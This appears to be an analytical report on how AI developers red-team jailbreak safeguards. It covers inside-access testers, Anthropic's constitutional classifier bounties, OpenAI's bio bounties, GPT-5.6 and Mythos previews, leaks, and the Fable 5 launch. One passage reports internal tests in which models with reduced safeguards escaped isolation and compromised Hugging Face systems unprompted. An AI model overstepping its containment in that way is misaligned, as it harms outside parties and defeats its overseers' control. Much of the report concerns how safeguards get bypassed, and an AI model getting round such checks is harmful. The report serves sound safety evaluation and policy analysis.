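A developer could measure the advantage of inside access by recruiting two groups of equally skilled testers, giving only one of them that access, and recording how many hours each group took and how many flags it triggered before reaching a universal jailbreak. The groups would have to be large enough that one exceptional person could not determine the result. Developers already pay for thousands of hours of testing, and a fraction of that time might be enough for a first estimate. OpenAI, for example, reported more than 5,000 hours in three campaigns on its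 biological safeguards in 2025, separate from UK AISI's work.

### Missing failures and possible leaks

Developers decide which findings to publish, which probably makes the record look somewhat better than it should. The 2025 accounts describe repaired flaws in some detail but omit how many reports led to no change and how long repairs usually took. However, OpenAI did publish unfavorable findings about GPT-5.6, reporting UK AISI's repeated successes against the model and the institute's warning that more jailbreaks were likely.

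The developers' and institutes' accounts described here record no leak of a jailbreak or of confidential safeguard details by a government or contracted tester. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't show the risk is negligible. Even if 30 testing projects had passed without a leak, the true risk could still be almost 10% per project, at 95% confidence. Some leaks would also be hard to detect. A tester could describe a method to a friend without copying a file, and the developer might see only an unusually well-prepared attacker after launch.

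An institute that holds safeguard documents and working jailbreaks needs strong security even if all its staff are honest, because its computers could leak them. During UK AISI's tests of its hacking abilities, GPT-5.6 ran code on an outside service while attempting an impossible task, which triggered a security alert at the institute. The credentials it used were not sensitive, and OpenAI does not report any leak of safeguard information. In October 2026, UK AISI published an update on recent security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

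Several testers work with more than one developer. UK AISI has had inside access at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Gray Swan has tested models from both companies. These testers can try what they learned from one system on another, which may uncover shared weaknesses sooner. But a breach at one of these organisations could expose the safeguards of several companies. Developers can reduce that risk by giving each tester only the documents needed for the current task and ending access when the work is finished, though testers will still remember what they saw.

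## Bug bounties and public challenges

Government institutes and contractors can try only a limited number of ideas. Bug bounties and public challenges bring in hundreds or thousands more people, but the developer usually knows much less about these participants. Anthropic has used both to test its constitutional classifiers and has published figures for several versions.

The name comes from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited content. A language model uses the list to write example requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

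### An invited test of a strict prototype

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards Anthropic had not yet deployed. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, whom it chose for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Of those invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered at least three blocks. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours over about two months. The true figure could be as low as 3,242 hours, so Anthropic usually says "over 3,000".

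Participants had to find one method that got the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic chose questions whose answers would not themselves be dangerous. An automatic grader compared each answer with those of an unrestricted model, and an answer passed if it earned at least half as many marks as the unrestricted model's. Participants knew the system's general design and, for most of the programme, could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

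None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report succeeded on more than five. The company paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, so Anthropic could not have released it. The grading also made some results look worse than they were, because many of the best reports earned marks with reworded, nearly innocent questions or with very long answers.

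Anthropic traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a software error. The system had kept sending text, up to roughly a hundred words, after a classifier flagged the answer. Better classifiers would not have fixed this error, nor some of the flaws that UK AISI reported to OpenAI.

### A week open to everyone

The public demonstration of February 2025 differed from the prototype bounty in almost every respect that affects the result:

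| | Prototype bounty, 2024 | Public demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Invited after an application | Anyone |
| Length | About two months | Seven days |
| Effect on ordinary users | About 44% of traffic refused | Apparently much smaller |
| Subject | Four kinds of weapon | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | Ten | Eight, in order |
| Feedback | One retry after grading | Automatic grading throughout |
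| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |

By then, Anthropic had developed classifiers that raised the share of traffic refused by only 0.38 percentage points compared with an unprotected model. The demonstration appears to have used this more practical design.

13,960 people tried the demonstration. Anthropic based its main figures on the 339 who passed the first question. They made more than 300,000 attempts over about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total, including prizes it had not originally promised.

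Each winner needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Participants who had passed seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. Most answers only just passed and contained less detail than an unrestricted model would have given.

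The open crowd attacked a different system than the selected group did and received far more feedback, so its success doesn't show that it found what the selected group had missed. Anthropic's next invited programme suggests that the prototype resisted attack largely because it blocked so much.

### An unreleased system in spring 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers that it had not released. Participants attacked the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an existing model. Anthropic started with people from the earlier bounty and accepted new applicants, again by invitation only.

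Anthropic later published results for a system protecting the same model, which appear to include results from this programme. In 695,000 attempts, participants found 13 serious flaws, which Anthropic defined as methods that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each of those four. Selected testers could therefore break classifiers practical enough to deploy, though some may have benefited from experience in the first bounty.

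The programme closed on 18 May, four days before Anthropic moved its participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had effective remedies available for every jailbreak found in its bounty and other testing. It did not say how many of these remedies it had applied before launch.

Anthropic also used the prototype bounty to check whether reports help against later attacks. It split about 16,000 prompts into an earlier and a later half, then trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier ones, using the method Peng and colleagues had tested. The later attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though Anthropic said deployment could take days.

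This is direct evidence that a bounty can improve a safeguard, but the result probably overstates the benefit. The same people wrote both halves of the attack set, so many of the later attacks may have been refinements of earlier ones, and nobody wrote them to defeat the retrained classifier. The retrained classifier also blocked more legitimate material, with false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

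### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic says further adversarial testing exposed two kinds of attack that exploited the use of separate classifiers for requests and answers. It replaced both classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks each part of an answer together with the request that produced it. Some successful attacks in the February demonstration had also disguised what the model was discussing, so the demonstration may have contributed to this change. Anthropic does not say which testers found the weaknesses, but it thanks its bounty participants, UK AISI, US CAISI and FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models.

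Anthropic made its other main changes to reduce the computing power needed. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more than the old pair, so Anthropic added a lightweight first check on all conversations. In the final version, this check is an internal probe like the one in Fable 5, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The whole system uses about 3.5% as much computing power as the old pair. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

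Anthropic put each version through the same kind of test:

| Classifier system | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Methods that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system with internal probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

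The last row's improvement over the first is based on a single flaw. If the final system had been no more secure than the original pair, the expected number of serious flaws in 198,000 attempts would have been about 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together give stronger evidence, with a combined rate less than half that of the original pair.

Conditions also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped participants, which makes the low counts more impressive. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for less universal attacks, so some people may have stopped looking for them.

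Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system that bounty participants had missed, although the experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. Public summaries can also leave out unfavourable details. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak of the first generation, probably the one from the public demonstration, but the technical paper reports four from a later test.

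### OpenAI's bounties after release

OpenAI has run its biology bounties on models that customers could already use. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT Agent and offered $25,000 to the first person to answer ten questions with one universal jailbreak. A team that needed several jailbreaks could win $10,000. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the offer for GPT-5 but also required jailbreaks to avoid triggering moderation. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but reduced the test to five questions and limited it to Codex Desktop, an OpenAI coding application.

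In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants in all four programmes had to apply or be invited, and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

A bounty on a released model gives attackers no head start, because anyone with an account can already attack it. But attackers may misuse a flaw while participants are still looking for it.

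Paying only the first finder discourages participants from waiting to report, since someone else may claim the prize. But once someone has claimed it, people who know of different jailbreaks have less reason to report them. The developer also learns less about how often people rediscover the same flaw, because later finders may not submit it.

OpenAI does not appear to have published results from any of these bounties, so outsiders don't know how many people took part, whether anyone won the main prize or what OpenAI fixed. They also don't know why it doubled the reward. Participants may have been finding too little, or jailbreaks may have become harder to find.

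### Whether finders keep jailbreaks for themselves

Microsoft's Internet Explorer 11 bounty showed that modest payments can persuade researchers to report flaws they would otherwise save for later. A participant who finds a universal jailbreak may have more alternatives to reporting it than someone who finds a flaw in an unfinished browser, because they could use the jailbreak at launch, sell it, or publish it to gain a reputation. The Decoder (2025) noted during Anthropic's demonstration that universal jailbreaks become more valuable as models become more capable, so a prize large enough for one model may be too small for the next.

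Anthropic calculated that its top reward of $26,000 came to $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours. Most participants earn far less because they never find a universal jailbreak. Payouts averaged about $15 per hour of effort in the public demonstration and about $20 in the prototype bounty. Low average pay may keep good testers away. But someone who has found a jailbreak has already put in the hours, and now chooses between the prize and whatever else the method could bring.

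As a hypothetical example, suppose someone who finds a jailbreak during early access could sell it for $100,000 after launch, but thinks it has only a 40% chance of still working by then. Waiting is worth $40,000 on average, so a $50,000 prize is large enough to compete with that, while a $25,000 prize is too small. Prizes and repairs reinforce each other. If reports often lead to repairs that also block similar methods, a jailbreak kept secret is less likely to survive until launch, and a smaller prize is enough.

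Anthropic considers black-market sales of jailbreaks an unlikely route to serious harm. The jailbreak would have to stay secret, though any buyer could report it for the bounty and others might find it independently. Buyers would also run a greater risk of detection. This argument is persuasive for a jailbreak sold to many people, but less so for a private sale to one well-funded buyer with no interest in the bounty. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for such markets and has said it may raise rewards if jailbreaks turn out to be worth more than it pays. It does not give a market price, so outsiders cannot judge whether its rewards are high enough.

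Some hoarded jailbreaks would be of little use. Anthropic asked 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. One group could use only the internet, another had an unrestricted model, and the third had a protected model and a jailbreak developed by an expert. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the internet group, while the group with the unrestricted model did significantly better. With only eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warns that other jailbreaks may preserve more of a model's ability.

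Vetting reduces the risk from dishonest participants but cannot remove it, because applicants can conceal their intentions. Narrow test questions also reduce this risk. The February winners had to adapt their methods from question to question, so even a winning entry was not a ready-made tool for a real project. But the developer learns less from a narrow test about how the safeguards handle other requests.

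Another risk of an open challenge is that participants can share successful approaches while it is still running. Anthropic itself published the general types of attack that had worked in February. It changed its classifiers before deploying them in May, which probably made some of that knowledge less useful. Anthropic did not say in its May report whether the winning universal jailbreak still worked on the deployed version. Trying that jailbreak again would have been a simple and valuable test of whether the challenge had helped attackers prepare.

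No published account of these bounties describes a participant who withheld a jailbreak to use after launch, but anyone who did this successfully would have kept it secret.

### Objections to confidentiality

Developers use NDAs partly to stop participants from publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that the agreements restrict much more than that. Anthropic's weapons bounty bars participants from discussing even resolved flaws without the company's consent, and OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Both researchers have a direct interest in the subject, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers and Gleave leads FAR.AI.

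One of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's objections is that the terms do not clearly allow a participant who finds an attack that works on several companies' models to warn the other companies. Unless the developer that receives the report warns them itself, it can fix its own model while the attack continues to work elsewhere. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to disclose how much they use that agreement.

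They also object that developers grade the reports themselves, often against marking schemes that participants cannot see. A company that advertises its resistance to jailbreaks has a reason to understate the severity of those that participants report, and a participant bound by an NDA cannot ask the public to judge. Anthropic had already shared sample marking schemes with participants in its later classifier tests, which partly addresses the complaint but does not provide an independent judge.

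Strict terms may also drive away good testers. Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's bounties, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online commenter who was interested in the GPT-5.5 bounty but thought the NDA was a lot to ask. A few comments can't show how many skilled people refuse to take part, but the concern is plausible because many security researchers build their careers on published findings.

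An NDA offers little protection against a participant who intends to keep a jailbreak secret, since the developer may never learn it exists. It mainly restrains people who are willing to report their findings but want to discuss them afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping exact prompts and harmful answers confidential, while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers. These terms would protect the most dangerous details nearly as well as a permanent ban on disclosure, though a general description may still help a skilled attacker.

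Anthropic already accepts similar terms for some cyber jailbreaks. After launching Fable 5, it opened a reporting channel that requires no NDA and lets researchers report the same flaw to other companies and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. This removes one obstacle to reporting, but the channel does not pay researchers, so it does not compete with anyone offering to buy a jailbreak.

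### Advice from the UK

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute published joint advice on such programmes in September 2025. The institute's *From bugs to bypasses* discusses how far methods for handling ordinary software flaws can be adapted to AI safeguards. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the advice draws partly on the institute's experience judging the Gray Swan agent contest.

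The two agencies broadly welcomed the bounties. As Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports, they advised developers to define the scope clearly, and to review their own safeguards and fix any weaknesses before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce. A developer also needs mature security processes and enough staff to sort through what may be many reports. Without these, it could pay people to find flaws that it then fails to fix.

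The agencies warned that such a programme does not automatically make a model safe or secure. They also left some of the hardest questions to further research, including what incentives participants need, how open a programme should be, and how developers should handle attacks that transfer between models.

A failure at Anthropic illustrates their warning. The company first deployed its biological weapons classifiers in May 2025 and ran bounties on them. Until April 2026, however, the classifiers did not check any traffic on the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Bounty participants could not have found the gap by attacking the classifiers, because the classifiers worked normally wherever they could test them.

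## Staged releases and previews for trusted partners

Unlike bounty participants, who set out to break a developer's safeguards, customers in a preview want to use the model, and most have no reason to attack it. A preview can still affect security because it gives the developer more time before public release and gives more people access to the model.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps in 2019, starting with the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters, in February. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI wanted to give people time between releases to study what the model could do and how others might misuse it.

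In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by its research partners, readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Outsiders had released their own model of the same size in August, so by November holding back the original gave little protection.

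GPT-2 had no classifiers or account bans, since anyone could download it and run it on their own computer. OpenAI could learn from each stage of the release but couldn't fix a version it had already published. The 2026 previews involve hosted models, so the developer can change the safeguards between stages.

### Thirteen days with GPT-5.6

OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, and released the model to everyone on 9 July. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, around 20 government-approved organisations took part, and OpenAI did not name them.

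OpenAI published a system card on each date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes the same layers of safeguards as the final card, and many of the figures are identical. Both cards report the repair that stopped the best automated jailbreak, so OpenAI had made it before any partner received the model. The results for the classifiers and the safety reasoner together barely moved:

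| Share of difficult test cases caught | Preview card, 26 June | Final card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, overall | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Cybersecurity, users' requests | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Cybersecurity, the model's answers | 81.0% | 79.8% |

In the final card's summary, OpenAI added that it had taken a more conservative approach, with Sol's cyber safeguards blocking roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. A comparison with previous models doesn't show how much of the increase came during the preview.

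If both generations of safeguards faced the same traffic, the earlier ones blocked at most 10% of what OpenAI now counts as potentially harmful. The tenfold increase could then be from 9% to 90%, or from 1% to 10%. The increase also doesn't measure how long an attacker needs to find a jailbreak, and UK AISI was still finding them within hours.

The source of the increase is also unclear. OpenAI found that its safety reasoner performed about as well as GPT-5.5's on offline tests. The new activation classifiers may have caught more, or OpenAI may have begun blocking kinds of work it used to allow. Blocking more kinds of work would act like Anthropic's safety margin and place a similar burden on legitimate users.

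OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter measures could interfere with harmless use. It let people in ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, and promised to reduce the disruption over time. But it gave no false-alarm rate for the launch settings, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra blocking mostly affected attackers or people doing ordinary security work.

The preview partners probably had little to do with the stricter settings. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the preview would help the company learn whether legitimate users could still work reliably, and that feedback would help it remove unnecessary blocks and delays. The final card links specific repairs to the four private red teams and UK AISI, not to the partners.

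The private red teams had started on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview, and testing continued while the partners used the model. The preview may have helped the safeguards mainly by giving professional testers 13 more days to find flaws and OpenAI more time to fix them. OpenAI could have gained the same time by postponing the launch, without giving any customer access.

### Project Glasswing

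Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to organisations responsible for widely used software. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and around 40 other organisations. In early June, 9to5Mac (2026) reported plans to expand the programme to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

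Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to fix their software before models with similar abilities reached attackers. It achieved a lot by that measure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reports that the model had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software by 22 May. Mozilla said it had used the preview to find and patch 271 in Firefox. Finding flaws is only part of the work, though, and Anthropic later planned to shift its support towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting patches installed.

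These flaws were in other people's software, so repairing them did not strengthen Claude's own safeguards, which Anthropic tested separately. A week after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic publicly released a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, with new safeguards that detect and block high-risk cyber requests. It had also experimented with reducing the model's cyber abilities during training. Anthropic planned to use what it learned from this release to prepare for a broad release of models as capable as Mythos.

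Separating the two releases let large numbers of people attack the new safeguards, while anyone who got past them reached only a weaker model. It also let trusted defenders use the stronger model without waiting for safeguards good enough for public release.

But attackers also had about eight weeks to study the new safeguards before Fable 5 appeared. Much of what they learned may have gone out of date, since far fewer old jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.7 in 0DIN's tests. However, those jailbreaks covered more than cyber misuse, and attackers with recent practice may have had better methods than those in 0DIN's catalogue.

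### Why partners find few flaws

A partner who uses a preview for legitimate work notices when a safeguard blocks a request by mistake, but is much less likely to notice when it fails to block something it should, because the answer looks useful. For example, a bank that uses a preview to check its own code may report 20 wrongly blocked requests and never learn that a small change of wording would have gotten the model to help attack another bank.

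Reports of mistaken blocks can still improve security indirectly. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests, the most the developer will accept. If partners' reports help cut that rate to 1%, the developer can make the classifier stricter without exceeding 2%. But loosening the classifier in response to complaints may make jailbreaks easier, so the developer should rerun the red team's attacks after each such change.

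Many partners also use a version with fewer safeguards than the public will face. When Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, it gave existing Mythos Preview users a version called Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic would lift some safeguards for this version. Defenders have good reason to want this, since they often need to show that a flaw is exploitable to persuade anyone to fix it. But they can't find weaknesses in a classifier that Anthropic has switched off for them.

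OpenAI has built a permanent programme around the same idea. Trusted Access for Cyber, part of its Daybreak initiative, lets vetted people and organisations get more help with security work. A similar programme serves biology researchers. Both programmes still include monitoring and prohibit the most dangerous help.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of cyber access. Daybreak Blue removes the system's cyber guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red provides models trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses less often. OpenAI measured how often each version completed requests for advanced and potentially dangerous help, such as developing a chain of exploits:

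| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue access | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the outer guardrails made almost no difference on this test because Sol itself refused nearly all the requests. The guardrails matter more once someone has gotten the model to comply, so ordinary requests from honest customers will seldom test them, even when they are on. Customers with access to GPT-5.6-Cyber can learn a lot about what the model can do but very little about how the public version would resist a jailbreak.

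In the simple model of help and harm, suppose attackers would find 20% of the flaws after launch, and the partners' use of a preview leads the developer to remove 1% of the flaws. If attackers have a 1% chance of learning of each flaw through the preview, the share they exploit rises from 20% to about 20.6%. If that chance is only 0.2%, the share falls to just under 20%. These numbers are invented, but when partners find so few flaws, a preview is likely to have only a small effect on safeguards, whether good or bad. Its value then depends mainly on what the partners do with the model and how the developer uses the extra time.

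### How outsiders get in

A preview can help attackers even if the developer chooses every partner well. Someone may steal a partner's password, or a person with access may share their account or misuse it. A partner may also give a contractor access without vetting them as carefully as the developer vetted the partner. People can copy details about the safeguards into messages and documents that remain after their access ends.

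In the best-documented case, a small group on a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by The Next Web. An employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped, and the group guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's past naming habits. The group used the model regularly and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's environment and had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected Anthropic's core systems.

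*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the group used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. It still had access when Bloomberg published its story, two weeks after the announcement.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports this concern. If 5,000 people each independently have a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. With 20,000 people, it is about 86%. Lindner also said that China must already have obtained the model, but his only evidence was how easily this group had done so.

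The intruders gained access to a powerful model, which is different from learning how to defeat a later model's safeguards. They could have misused Mythos Preview at once. Neither account reports that they obtained internal documents about safeguards or developed a jailbreak. Anthropic was still developing the safeguards for a general release, so practice on the preview would have taught them little about Fable 5's classifiers. They could have learned what the model could do and which tasks were worth attempting, which might save time later.

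An attacker with leaked access to the GPT-5.6 preview would have gained little from using the model's abilities early, because general release was only two weeks away. But the preview ran on nearly the same safeguards as the launch, so a jailbreak found during the preview and kept secret could still have worked after launch if OpenAI's later repairs didn't block it. Thirteen days is plenty of time for someone as skilled as UK AISI's testers to find one. The safeguards section of the final card mentions no unauthorised use of the preview, though OpenAI might not have detected a shared account.

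What preview users learned may also have stayed useful well after the launch. OpenAI applied the same set of safeguards to its August updates to GPT-5.6 that the July card describes. It may have retrained individual classifiers since then, but an attacker who understood the general design in June could probably still use that knowledge in August.

Developers have tightened access in response to such risks. By GPT-5.6's general release, OpenAI required individual members of its cyber programme to turn on stronger account security or lose access to its most cyber-capable models. From September it also required them to use hardware security keys, small devices that make a stolen password much less useful. IT Brief UK reports further restrictions on high-risk organisations and places. These measures work better against theft than against an approved user who decides to help an attacker.

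A developer can also let people benefit from a model without giving them direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that direct access is the riskiest kind because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. A service that only scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws would give such a user far less opportunity to do so. Outsiders would also learn less about the safeguards, so the developer would still need red teams with direct access.

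Reduced safeguards can be dangerous even when the user is honest. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cyber tests in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not instructed them to target the company. A partner with a similarly permissive model therefore needs to contain it as well as keep intruders out.

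### Previews at a government's request

The request to limit GPT-5.6 came from discussions with two White House offices, for science and technology policy and for national cybersecurity. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In its milder public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

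According to TechSpot, the administration believed a staggered release would give US intelligence agencies time to look for dangers before criminals and rogue foreign governments got the technology. Officials were reportedly worried about attacks on critical and military infrastructure. They had some reason for concern, since OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of developing exploits while using only about a third as much output. Attackers who defeated the safeguards could soon get comparable abilities for less money.

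Delaying a release is useful if the agencies examine the model in the meantime and the developer acts on what they find. But the agencies could do this without the developer giving any customers access. Approving customers one by one mainly reduces the number of people who might misuse the model during the delay. It does not select customers for their skill at finding jailbreaks, and the government's criteria for approving organisations were unclear. The safeguards section of OpenAI's final card credits findings to UK AISI and private firms, but none to a US agency.

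Intelligence agencies may also have mixed motives. An agency that finds a way past the safeguards can report it or keep it for its own operations, much like the governments in Axelrod and Iliev's model. There is no evidence that any agency kept a jailbreak of GPT-5.6. A government that wants previews to strengthen safeguards could reduce this risk by assigning the testing to a body whose job is to report flaws, such as US CAISI.

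OpenAI complied but objected to making the arrangement permanent. It argued in the preview announcement that government control over access keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders, including partners in other countries. It accepted the preview as a short-term step towards wider release while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

OpenAI's objection has merit, although the company has an obvious commercial interest in releasing its models quickly. Defenders outside the approved group have to wait, even if attackers already have tools of similar strength. Choosing customers individually would also be slow if every developer needed approval for every model, and companies with good political connections might get access first. The harm was modest for GPT-5.6 because the preview lasted only 13 days, but it would be much greater if previews regularly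 took months.

OpenAI does not object to early government testing in general. Its later policy proposals include stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. A government could follow that advice by requiring tests and a response to serious findings, without deciding which companies may use the model first.

### Rules on early testing

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asked AI companies to let the federal government review their most advanced models before public release. TechSpot noted later that month that the government still had no standard framework for assessing them. This means OpenAI agreed to a preview before the rules for it were ready. The voluntary tests of hacking abilities that the government later adopted can show how much damage a model might do without safeguards, but not necessarily how hard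 the safeguards are to defeat.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should have qualified independent evaluators test those models. Developers can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The code also lists staged access as a possible safety measure. For example, a developer could start with vetted users and let in more as monitoring shows how people use the model.

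In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices align with the code and with California's law on advanced AI. Under the European approach, developers are expected to have their models independently tested and may also offer a customer preview. That priority fits the evidence from GPT-5.6, where professional testers reported the jailbreaks and the preview gave OpenAI more time to respond.

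Government control can also keep good testers out. The White House reportedly asked that UK AISI not receive new models until US authorities had tested them, then reportedly reversed the request. UK AISI had broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round. The policy was meant to find threats early, but delaying UK AISI's access could have left developers with less time to fix the jailbreaks it found.

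## The Claude Fable 5 launch of June 2026

Government testers, contractors and bounty hunters spent weeks attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June 2026. Anthropic switched it off three days later, after researchers at Amazon reported a way round the safeguards and the US government responded with export controls. The public record of the launch is unusually full but has gaps at some important points.

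### Testing before release

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* puts the testing at thousands of hours in total, divided among the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams. None of them found a universal jailbreak, but several found narrower ones. In the system card, Anthropic gave these results for the cyber safeguards:

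| Tester | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Single harmful answers within hours; later, sometimes several steps of a longer attack |
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each limited to one task |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another method | An exploit for a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks |
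| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Not stated | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 exchanges per run | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so a failure to complete one normally meant that the safeguards had worked. Most of the contractors attacked Opus 4.8, protected by similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be perfect. It promised quick updates if a universal jailbreak became public.

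UK AISI's results are the most informative because it attacked the launch version. Its testers could not yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably, but they were still improving their attack when Anthropic released the model. A dishonest tester with the same skill and access could have had a partly working jailbreak on launch day that Anthropic had never seen.

It is harder to tell how much the testing improved the safeguards. Anthropic does not say which outside reports led to changes, and the attacks it says it added to the classifiers' training data came from its own automated attackers. Trajectory Labs had to adapt its attack because the safeguards had changed, but outsiders' reports may not have prompted the change. Anthropic also does not name any US agency in its account of these tests, so the public can't tell what the government's testers thought of the safeguards before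 launch.

### The safety margin

Anthropic did not rely only on finding jailbreaks in advance. It also relied on the wide safety margin around its classifiers.

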